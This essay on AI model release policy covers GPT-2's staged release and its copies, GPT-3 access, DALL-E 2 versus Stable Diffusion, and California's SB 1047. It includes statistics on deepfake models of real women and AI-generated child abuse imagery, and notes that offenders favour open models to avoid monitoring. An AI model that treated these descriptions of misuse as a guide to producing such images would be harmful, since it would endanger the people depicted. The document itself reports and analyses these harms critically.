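On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but declined to publish the full version because it feared misuse. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months but set no end date for the restriction. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, and by predicting one word after another it could continue any passage a user typed. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story featuring a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz.

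GPT-2 described unicorns as having one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and models like Claude Mythos are now far more capable. But because the restriction on GPT-2 ended long ago, we can check how long it lasted, who got around it and whether the feared harm occurred.

### Four sizes over nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters (also called weights). The larger versions wrote more coherent text. OpenAI published the smallest in February, then the others from smaller to larger.

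| Date in 2019 | Version published | Who could use the full model or a close copy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI's staff, and some journalists who tried it |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI's staff and a few approved research partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | The same people, until two students published a close copy two days later |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Anyone |

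OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so both these figures and the later ones appear in writing from the time.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or faked content on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model and that it was not sure limiting the release was right. It hoped to limit how many groups could publish such a model at first, and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

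In May OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" and said that before each step it would consider how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of the model, how much human effort this took, how soon others were likely to publish similar models, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already available. It would also consider demand from people with good uses for the model.

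OpenAI's staff had other motives as well. In Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, a senior employee given the name Cameron says that withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic. Progress was fast, and OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to caution before models became really dangerous. It also wanted to frame the debate before Google published something similar. Getting researchers used to caution is a weaker reason for a restriction than preventing harm, because it would justify withholding even a safe model.

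### The critics

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued for release in an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them does not protect anyone from fallout, whereas a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be faked, but since Photoshop nearly everyone knows. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of text in the same way, and thought publicity about the technology would help.

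This argument is stronger against some of OpenAI's worries than others. A reader who knows about machine-written news may doubt a strange story, but still can't tell which of 200 glowing restaurant reviews are real, and may distrust the honest ones too. Spammers need only a few people in a million to believe them. The Gradient's opposing article, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, added that people had never relied so much on social media to learn what was true.

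Zhang also thought that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious user. But the letter had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and according to a correction, the correct samples were much closer in quality to OpenAI's hand-picked stories.

Zhang was willing to accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. This would have been milder than an open-ended delay, because a small firm can plan a product around a known date and the developer cannot quietly keep the model to itself. But the date may arrive just after a test has gone badly, so a sensible commitment would let the developer postpone if it published its reasons.

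Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract press attention and of preventing other scientists from checking its results. The coverage was excitable, and Ruder, in *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, complained of "fear-mongering headlines", including one that called GPT-2 too dangerous to make public. Later that month, Anandkumar joined OpenAI's representatives in a live discussion, TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019).

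The interviews in Shevlane's thesis suggest that the worry inside OpenAI was real. Cameron recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop in an airport and being startled by how good it was. But Shevlane also explains why other researchers were suspicious. A laboratory can hardly call its model newly dangerous without implying that it has made a breakthrough, and researchers compete for credit. Many saw GPT-2 as a larger version of what everyone was already building.

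Academics complained that they could not study the full model. OpenAI's six-month report named only four outside research groups, which worked under agreements that barred them from sharing the model. They were studying how easily disinformation fools people, how terrorists might use GPT-2, its biases, and how to detect its text. Everyone else had to wait for the public release. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered Zellers's group only a demo of one of the mid-sized versions, without access to the weights. The group could not do its research that way, so it built its own model.

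OpenAI could have admitted more researchers without publishing the weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release. Researchers would then have less reason to fear that they would lose access over an unflattering finding. A board would also have had to decide how much to trust each applicant, since every extra copy of the weights increases the chance of a leak.

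### The copies

The academics' complaint was stronger because people with money or a sponsor could train their own version, and several groups did so within months.

Zellers's group published its model, Grover, in late May. It trained Grover specifically to write fake news, and people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The group also found that an adapted version of Grover was good at detecting machine-written news. At first it kept the largest version off the internet but sent it to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers looked up their names on Google. This check was much weaker than OpenAI's but excluded far fewer people.

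In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a copy of the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. The project had taken about 200 hours and €600–800 of Leahy's own money. Google supplied most of the computing for free, which Leahy valued at about $43,000. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had seemed to be hoarding information, and that calling the model too dangerous to release had made copying it more attractive.

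OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2 then spoke to Leahy, who learned more about the dangers but was still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, conceded that releasing this model would do little harm. But Shlegeris argued that, before anyone built something truly dangerous, researchers needed a custom of letting one another take time over safety. This persuaded Leahy, who did not want to be known as the first person to break such a custom, to withhold the copy.

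The public lost very little from the decision, because Leahy had already reported in an *Addendum* that the copy performed significantly worse than OpenAI's original. The decision is therefore better evidence of whether a stranger would cooperate than of whether cooperation prevented harm.

In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a close copy of the full model. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, estimates that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Neither student had worked on language models before. They argued that publishing their copy was reasonable because so many people could replicate the model, and because such models were also the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They had tried to contact OpenAI's researchers about technical details but got no answer.

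The students told Shevlane that they had in fact used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google on ten attempts to copy GPT-2, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. Google had a commercial reason to donate the computing, because it wanted researchers to write programs for its chips instead of Nvidia's. OpenAI's delay depended on restraint by companies that stood to gain from helping people copy the model.

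In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, CTRL, which let users specify the style of the text, such as that of a conspiracy forum. Others held back. Hugging Face, a company that supports openness in AI, said it would not publish a larger version before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 also waited, although it thought OpenAI had overestimated the danger. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights. However, as with the unilateralist's curse, one release was enough to make such a model public, and two had now been published.

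Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed public access to a model like the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months, although OpenAI withheld its own for nearly nine. During the last two months, anyone seriously intending harm could have downloaded a substitute. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a complete test case of staged release. Finishing the plan may have been useful to future developers, but it no longer kept the technology from criminals.

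### What OpenAI found, and what the absence of misuse means

OpenAI published its findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, issued in August and revised in November. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by different versions of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. By this measure, the full model was only slightly more convincing than the version OpenAI had already published in August, so releasing it would add little risk. OpenAI gave this as a reason for the release.

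Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause.

OpenAI also trained a detector that was about 95 per cent accurate at identifying text written by the full model. When machine-written text is rare, most of the text that such a detector flags can still be human-written. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and that the detector misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI said that the detector was not accurate enough to use alone. A simpler method's accuracy fell from 88 per cent on text from the smallest model to 74 per cent on text from the largest.

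Finally, OpenAI looked for misuse and found no strong evidence of it. People on some online forums had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and similar schemes, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had gone further. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. A competent propagandist would not have disclosed using GPT-2, and convincing fake text is hard to notice.

Critics could say that the low level of misuse proved the danger had been overstated, while defenders could say that the delay had worked. We would expect little misuse if GPT-2 was never much use to criminals, with or without a delay, but also if it was dangerous and the delay kept it from them while others prepared. So we can't tell from the low level of misuse which explanation is right.

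The period after people could download the full model or a close copy provides better evidence. If the delay had only postponed the harm, misuse should have risen from late August, but OpenAI had seen no such rise by November. The delay could have prevented the harm only if someone had used the time to build defences that worked, and OpenAI's own detector was not ready to protect a website. The more likely explanation for GPT-2 itself is that the danger was overstated, though two or three months of watching public forums is a short test.

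OpenAI may still have had good reason to wait. In February nobody had done the Cornell survey or tested the detector, and a few months' delay to a text generator did little harm to most people, who could use the smaller versions in the meantime. But OpenAI was poorly prepared to use the time the policy was meant to provide. Cameron told Shevlane that a colleague had pointed out in April how far OpenAI was from having enough research to make good decisions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) observes that substantial research into social effects usually takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. A developer that wants to justify a delay by what it will learn needs the researchers in place when the delay begins.

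Clark later became more cautious about using such predictions. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes, Clark looked back on GPT-2 and warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because people are bad at judging how severe the effects will be. Clark added that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. A staged release has the advantage that the company can end it, as OpenAI did.

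The cost of training a comparable model protected the delay, but that barrier has since disappeared. According to a post quoted by Willison (2026), training a model of GPT-2's quality took about three hours and $73 in January 2026, compared with $43,000 in 2019.

### AI Dungeon, from GPT-2 to GPT-3

AI Dungeon shows what these choices meant for a small developer. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, had made an early version of this text adventure game with a smaller GPT-2. In December 2019, a month after OpenAI published the full model, Walton released a much better version. Players could type any action, and GPT-2, which Walton had fine-tuned on existing adventure stories, wrote what happened next.

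Walton needed nobody's approval, because OpenAI's licence let people copy, alter and sell the software. OpenAI only asked them to use it responsibly and to say when GPT-2 had written something, and Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce those requests. The game was still expensive to run. Each player's session had to download several gigabytes of weights, and the bills rose so quickly that volunteers helped by sharing the file among themselves, which they could do because it was legal to copy.

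OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 but, unlike with GPT-2, kept the weights private. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Developers had to apply for access, describe what they wanted to build and wait for an invitation. They paid for the text they processed, followed OpenAI's content rules and needed its approval before opening a product to the public. OpenAI kept the waiting list until November 2021.

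Walton's company, Latitude, got early access, and by July 2020 it was offering paying subscribers a GPT-3 version of the game. The new model followed a plot better and wrote more convincing characters. Latitude also did not have to train or host a model of that size, which it could not have afforded. On the view that freedom is the range of things you can do, GPT-3 made Latitude freer, and applicants still on the waiting list had reason to want the same access.

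But Latitude now depended on OpenAI for its best product. In April 2021 OpenAI found that some players were using the game to produce sexual stories about children, and told Latitude to stop it. Latitude quickly added a filter, which also blocked innocent stories, including one that mentioned an eight-year-old laptop. Latitude also told players that its staff might read private stories the filter had flagged, and many were furious.

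OpenAI had a serious reason to intervene, and a responsible games company might have acted without being told. But thousands of players who had done nothing wrong lost some privacy and some of the game, and Latitude had to satisfy a supplier that could end its access. With GPT-2, Latitude could have chosen its own filter and taken time to test it. It could also have done nothing, which is why an AI developer that worries about misuse prefers to keep control of its model.

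Latitude's position improved as other models appeared. It later used one from AI21 and GPT-J, an open-weight model from a group that Leahy had helped to found. Some unhappy players moved to NovelAI, a competitor built on open-weight models. Larger alternatives took longer. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. *In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022) described it as an open alternative to GPT-3. For the first year or so, a small firm that wanted GPT-3's quality could not get it from another supplier.

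In October 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board to propose that the company itself release a model of that quality that could run on an ordinary person's computer, before a rival did. In the email, which Willison quotes from the evidence in a later lawsuit, Altman wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Companies like Latitude, however, would have gained a model that nobody could withdraw. OpenAI did not go ahead at the time. Lambert, in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, described the model OpenAI was preparing in 2025 as its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

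## DALL-E 2's waiting list and Stable Diffusion's open release, 2022

In 2022 two companies launched programs that generate images from written descriptions. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own computers, behind a waiting list and content rules. Stability AI, a London startup, let anyone download the weights of Stable Diffusion. The two programs did much the same job and came out within five months of each other, so they are easier to compare than GPT-2 and GPT-3, which differed greatly in ability. But this was not a controlled experiment, because the programs also differed in quality, price and training data, and users chose which one to use.

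### The two releases

OpenAI first gave DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring of 2022, then admitted about 1,000 people a week. On 20 July, in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), OpenAI promised to invite a million people from the waiting list over the following weeks, which would have taken 19 years at the earlier pace. Each would get 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. On 28 September OpenAI dropped the waiting list. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

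Developers who wanted to put DALL-E 2 into their own products waited longer. A few customers tested a version for developers, but OpenAI did not open it to everyone else until 3 November (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022).

Stability AI also released its model in steps, but finished within weeks. Just over a thousand researchers got it in the second week of August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), and the public got it on 22 August. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits researchers at the company Runway and at a university in Munich with leading the model's development.

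Under the terms in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, people could use the model commercially but had to pass on its rules about legal and ethical use to their own customers. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer had. It came with a filter for unwanted images, but Stability AI told users they could easily adjust the filter.

| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
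|---|---|---|
| First outside users | 200 people, spring 2022 | About 1,000 researchers, August 2022 |
| Open to everyone | 28 September | 22 August |
| Open to developers for their own products | 3 November | 22 August |
| Who controls the filter | OpenAI | Whoever runs the model |
| Early use, by the companies' own figures | 1.5 million users in September | 200,000 developers and over 1 million users of Stability AI's website by October |

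Ordinary users waited at most about six months for DALL-E 2, and developers about seven. For the last part of that time, they could use Stable Diffusion instead, either on their own hardware or on Stability AI's website, DreamStudio.

### Whether competition ended the waiting list

OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion became public. That day, the blog post *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) quoted a commenter who thought DALL-E had "missed the boat" while its rivals caught up.

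OpenAI gave a different reason. It wrote that it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, violent and other prohibited requests and had developed new ways to detect misuse. It did not mention competitors, though a company has little reason to admit to acting under pressure from a rival.

OpenAI had already gone from 200 users to a million invitations before Stable Diffusion was public, so it was probably heading for open access anyway. Competition may have brought the date forward, but we can't tell by how much, if at all. The pressure could also have come from Midjourney, a closed competitor that launched the same year. Altman's October 2022 email about getting ahead of rivals' open text models makes it more plausible that OpenAI was thinking about open competitors, but he sent it after the waiting list had ended.

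The waiting list protected the public much less after 22 August, because anyone still on it could use Stable Diffusion, which OpenAI's rules did not cover. OpenAI kept its filters when it ended the list. If the filters worked, they restricted people less than the list did, because they blocked only prohibited requests. The best argument for the list is that OpenAI needed to watch a limited number of users for a few months to make the filters good enough.

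### What small developers built

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, argued that AI would fulfil its promise only if it was "open and accessible to all". In a statement carried by AIwire (2022), he said the company was returning power to developer communities, which would lead to new applications. His argument is close to Hayek's case for giving a freedom to everyone.

Stability AI raised $101 million in October 2022. In the funding announcement, Gaurav Gupta of the investment firm Lightspeed said the open model and its developer communities let the company innovate rapidly. Both men stood to make money if people believed them, so their statements are weak evidence that open release produces more innovation.

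The early figures were impressive, however. More than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed the model within eight weeks. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion startup Stability AI raises 101 million* reported that DreamStudio's users had made over 170 million images and that Stable Diffusion had more than ten million daily users across all channels. The daily figure must be partly a guess, since nobody can count how often people run a downloaded model at home. The download figure doesn't measure how many developers built a business on the model, and some of them will have tried it for an evening and forgotten about it.

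Volunteers wrote free interfaces for Stable Diffusion, such as AUTOMATIC1111's web UI and later ComfyUI, so that people could run the model without writing code. Plug-ins added it to image editors such as Photoshop and Krita. Many people fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. An illustrator could use LoRA to teach the model a style, and a furniture shop could teach it a range of chairs. DALL-E 2's users could not fine-tune that model because OpenAI did not release its weights.

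Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, cite a count of more than 100,000 fine-tuned variants of Stable Diffusion on the website Civitai alone. They also found that the two most popular versions of the model on Hugging Face still had a combined 5 million downloads a month more than two years after the release. People have used image generators for architecture, animation, teaching and online advertising.

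Civitai, founded in 2022, is a business that depends on open models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that it had about 3 million registered users and 12–13 million monthly visitors by November 2024, and had raised more than $5 million. Its users share model variants and images, and can pay one another to make them. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these paid requests, called bounties, from October 2023 to January 2025. Most were for tools that would make a model draw something it had not learned to draw, and 84 per cent had led to an award. A closed developer could also have built such a marketplace, but would have decided which tools people could sell.

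By Civitai's ratings, 43 per cent of the bounties included an example image with adult content, and the share rose over time. Adult content about invented characters is legal in many countries, and under Mill's harm principle other people's dislike of it is no reason to ban it. But 323 bounties, about 7 per cent, were for images of real people. Some of these were for explicit images, which Civitai prohibited, and most of the targets were famous women.

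### Images of real people without their consent

People were making fake sexual images of women well before 2022. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the problem to face-swapping software that Reddit users used on celebrities in 2017. Stable Diffusion and its successors made the images more realistic and much easier to produce.

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to count the tools for depicting particular people. They first collected the public descriptions of every Civitai model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024, and they made no images themselves. The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Some depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted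 women, one a man and two mixed groups.

The researchers then labelled 15,349 variants of two open model families by hand, leaving out those that few people had used. They counted a variant as a deepfake model if its name or description pointed to an identifiable person, whether or not the purpose was sexual.

| Model family | Variants examined | Deepfake models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 | 7.3% |
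| Flux, released by Black Forest Labs in August 2024 | 4,358 | 1,271 | 29% |

Women were the subjects of 96 per cent of the deepfake models.

Defenders of open release can point out that about 90 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants were neither deepfake models nor openly sexual. Critics can reply that deepfake and sexual models made up a much larger share of the Flux variants, and that one model can produce any number of images. Both are right, but these figures measure the number of models rather than the number of victims. We don't know how many of the 14.9 million downloads led to a sexual image, or how many people downloaded the same model twice. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2 per cent "nude", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so makers had good reason not to advertise that purpose. Hawkins worked for Google DeepMind, which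 develops closed image generators, while doing this research, though Google did not fund it.

Some offenders use the same technology to make sexual abuse imagery of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes such imagery, recorded 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF placed 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos. Girls appeared in 97 per cent of the AI images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

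The rise continued in 2026, when IWF (2026) found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first six months than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports a count of 6,310, about 40 per cent above the 2025 total for still images.

These figures count only what analysts found and assessed, so they will rise if analysts search more, and they omit whatever offenders keep to themselves. AI material is still a small part of the abuse imagery the IWF handles. The 2022 release can't be blamed for all of it, because the first Stable Diffusion made only still pictures and the surge in videos must owe a lot to later systems. But the IWF reports that offenders prefer open models, which nobody monitors, and that some of their forums forbid members to use online services for fear that the police could trace them. This is good evidence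 that keeping a model on a company's computers deters some of the worst users.

It does not deter all of them. In December 2025 people used Grok, the closed system on Elon Musk's social network X, to make thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. The next month, after a public outcry, X said it would stop Grok editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes and would block similar images in countries where they are illegal, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). A closed model with poor safeguards can therefore do great harm, perhaps more quickly than an open one, because millions of people already use the service that offers it. But X could change Grok for everyone at once, while Stability AI could not change the copies of its model that people had downloaded.

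### Whose freedom counts

People depicted in AI-generated images have a claim to freedom too, so limits on open release can protect freedom as well as restrict it. The IWF recounts that Mara Wilson, who starred in the film *Matilda* as a child, described being depicted in AI-generated abuse imagery as "losing control of one's own narrative". Survivors of earlier abuse, including a woman now in her twenties whose abuse ended when she was eight, have found that offenders use old photographs of them to produce new scenes.

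Women also give up things they would otherwise do. Ding and colleagues describe victims who withdraw from online life for fear of harassment, and cite a 2024 investigation that found tens of thousands of fake intimate images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. If a woman decides not to stand for office because of this abuse, she loses a much more important option than a designer loses by having to use a filtered image generator.

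Many people lose some freedom even if nobody ever makes a fake image of them. On Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, a schoolgirl is less free if her classmates can all produce a convincing fake from her profile picture, because she depends on every one of them choosing not to. In a 2024 Girlguiding survey cited by the IWF, 59 per cent of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 said they worried that someone would use AI to fake images of them or impersonate them. The National Crime Agency and the IWF now advise parents not to post their children's photographs publicly. That advice may be sensible, but following it means that people who have done nothing wrong have to change how they live, and critics object to restrictions on AI for the same reason.

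Innocent people lose something on both sides, so we have to compare their losses. An illustrator who cannot download a model loses some money, convenience and control over her work. A person whose classmates pass around a fake sexual image of her may lose friends, sleep and her place at school. One victim has a stronger claim than one illustrator, but there are many more illustrators than victims, and keeping one model closed would prevent only some of the abuse, because other tools exist. To judge Stable Diffusion's release, we would need to know how much abuse it added, and nobody has measured that.

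### Punishing the makers instead

A common reply is that the law should punish people who make these images and leave the tool alone. The law punishes forgers without banning pens, and cameras are legal even though they can be used to abuse children. Howard makes the same argument about AI in general. It is appealing here because most people who downloaded Stable Diffusion have never harmed anyone with it.

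For this to work, the law has to forbid the act, the police have to find the offender, and the threat of punishment has to deter others. Lawmakers have made fairly good progress on the first. The United Kingdom has made it a crime to share sexually explicit deepfakes, and its law on child abuse imagery covers AI-generated pictures. South Korea has criminalised even possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes. US federal law requires websites to remove intimate images that victims report, and Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws. There are still gaps. Several states forbid "creating" such images without making clear whether that applies to the user, the app or the company that trained the model. A US district court has also held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated child abuse imagery, though not its production.

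Finding the offender is harder. In South Korea in 2024, people spread thousands of fake images through Telegram groups linked to more than 200 schools, universities and even the military. More than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers. Police can therefore catch people who share images among their acquaintances, though it is doubtful that many of these teenagers had considered the sentence they might face. Someone who runs an open model at home and shares the results over an encrypted network is much less likely to be caught. This is a serious problem for the argument that the tool should be left unrestricted and its misuse punished, because punishment depends on evidence, and an online service keeps records that a downloaded model does not.

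So far, the threat of punishment has not kept up with the technology. The best test of deterrence would compare convictions with offences. Without those totals, we can look at whether the material has become rarer, and it has not. The IWF's counts have risen, and British children made 420 reports of suspected fake sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Not all of these images necessarily involved AI. Some of the laws are also very new, and the numbers might have risen even faster without them.

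Even a successful prosecution comes too late for the victim, because a court can imprison the person who made an image but cannot delete every copy of it. The problem is smaller for a crime such as fraud, where a court can order the offender to repay the money.

Pressure on intermediary companies has had quicker results. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped handling its payments (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same month Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people, which it attributed partly to payment processors and partly to new laws in the US and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Hawkins and colleagues added a note to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), saying the ban would remove every model they had counted.

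Civitai later deleted at least 50,000 models. Some soon reappeared elsewhere, as the title of 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* indicates. If that figure is about right, one in ten was back on a major public site. That is a failure, but a curious teenager would still have found far fewer of these models than before. Determined users could keep the copies they already had.

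Such pressure also harms people who weren't making deepfakes. When the card processor cut off Civitai, nobody could use a card to buy the site's currency or start a membership. A payment company can do this without a hearing or an appeal, and a small firm may have no alternative. The concern about OpenAI's power over Latitude applies here too. A published law that says what a host must remove would be fairer than a card company's decision, and less likely to affect lawful businesses.

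The United Kingdom has partly done this by distinguishing general tools from those built for abuse. Adapting an AI model to produce child sexual abuse imagery, or giving such a model to others, is now a crime there, and developing one carries up to five years in prison. The law does not forbid downloading Stable Diffusion. Strict supporters of punishing only misuse might object that it still restricts a tool, but no honest illustrator needs that tool. Models of named adults are a harder case, because people also use them for satire and for pictures of themselves. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosting sites ask for evidence that the person depicted has consented, which would allow most of these uses but might prevent satire.

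Developers can also reduce the harm before they publish a model. Ding and colleagues note that researchers found pornography and known child abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. Removing this material before training would have had very little effect on legitimate users. It would not have solved the problem, because models can sometimes combine harmless things they have learned into something abusive, and fine-tuning can restore what a developer took out. The United Kingdom is also giving organisations such as the IWF legal permission to test models for this ability, which is otherwise difficult because even testers commit a crime if they make such images. This testing is most valuable before an open release, while the developer can still fix any problems.

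## California's SB 1047 and the fear that safety law shuts out startups

Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to test their most expensive models for catastrophic dangers before offering them to anyone, whether as a service or as downloadable weights. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

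Opponents of SB 1047 said it would drive startups out of AI, and opponents of later safety bills have said much the same. The bill never became law, so nobody can measure its effect on startups, but its text shows which firms it would have covered.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of calculations but not the $100 million, which would only have risen with inflation.

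Under the bill, a firm that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and spent more than $10 million on them. If 10²⁶ calculations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost $30 million, so a firm could have spent well over $10 million without reaching the threshold. The $10 million condition would have exempted additional firms only once the price of computing had fallen by about two-thirds.

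The bill targeted "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Deaths or damage on that scale also counted if an AI system caused them while acting with little human supervision and the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The bill took some account of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

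SB 1047 required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, write a detailed safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The shutdown requirement covered only training and copies the developer controlled, so developers did not have to be able to disable copies that other people ran on their own computers.

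California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The main fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or was an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

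### What three firms would have owed

A startup that sells a legal research assistant and sends its customers' questions to a paid service such as OpenAI's would have had no duties under SB 1047, because it trains no model. The bill would even have given the startup some protection, by voiding any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to the developer's customers in return for access.

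A second startup that downloaded an open-weight model and spent $50,000 fine-tuning it to read medical scans would also have had no duties under the bill, because the fine-tuning threshold was $10 million. The company that trained the original model would have kept its duties. The bill's definition of a modified copy appears to contain a drafting error, because read literally it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. But the bill also required the original developer to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications of any kind, so the developer could hardly have ignored the cheap ones.

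A third firm that spent $120 million training a new model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have had to meet every requirement described above. It would also have had to publish a redacted safety plan, pay for an outside audit every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. If the firm rented its computers, the data centre's owner would have had to record the firm's identity, means of payment and purpose, much as sellers would have done under Mill's proposed register for buyers of poison.

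That third firm could still be a startup. A new laboratory with 40 staff, $150 million from investors and no sales would have had the same duties as Google, because the bill had no revenue threshold. If audits and lawyers cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company with $100 billion in sales, but more than 1 per cent of all the money the laboratory had raised. The laboratory would be right to call this unfair, though $2 million is small compared with the $120 million it spent on computing.

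### What the opponents feared

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, argued that the bill's thresholds would burden startups because they were arbitrary and could change. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a protest letter from more than a hundred founders. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had recently founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt universities and small companies most and would burden open models with a "kill switch".

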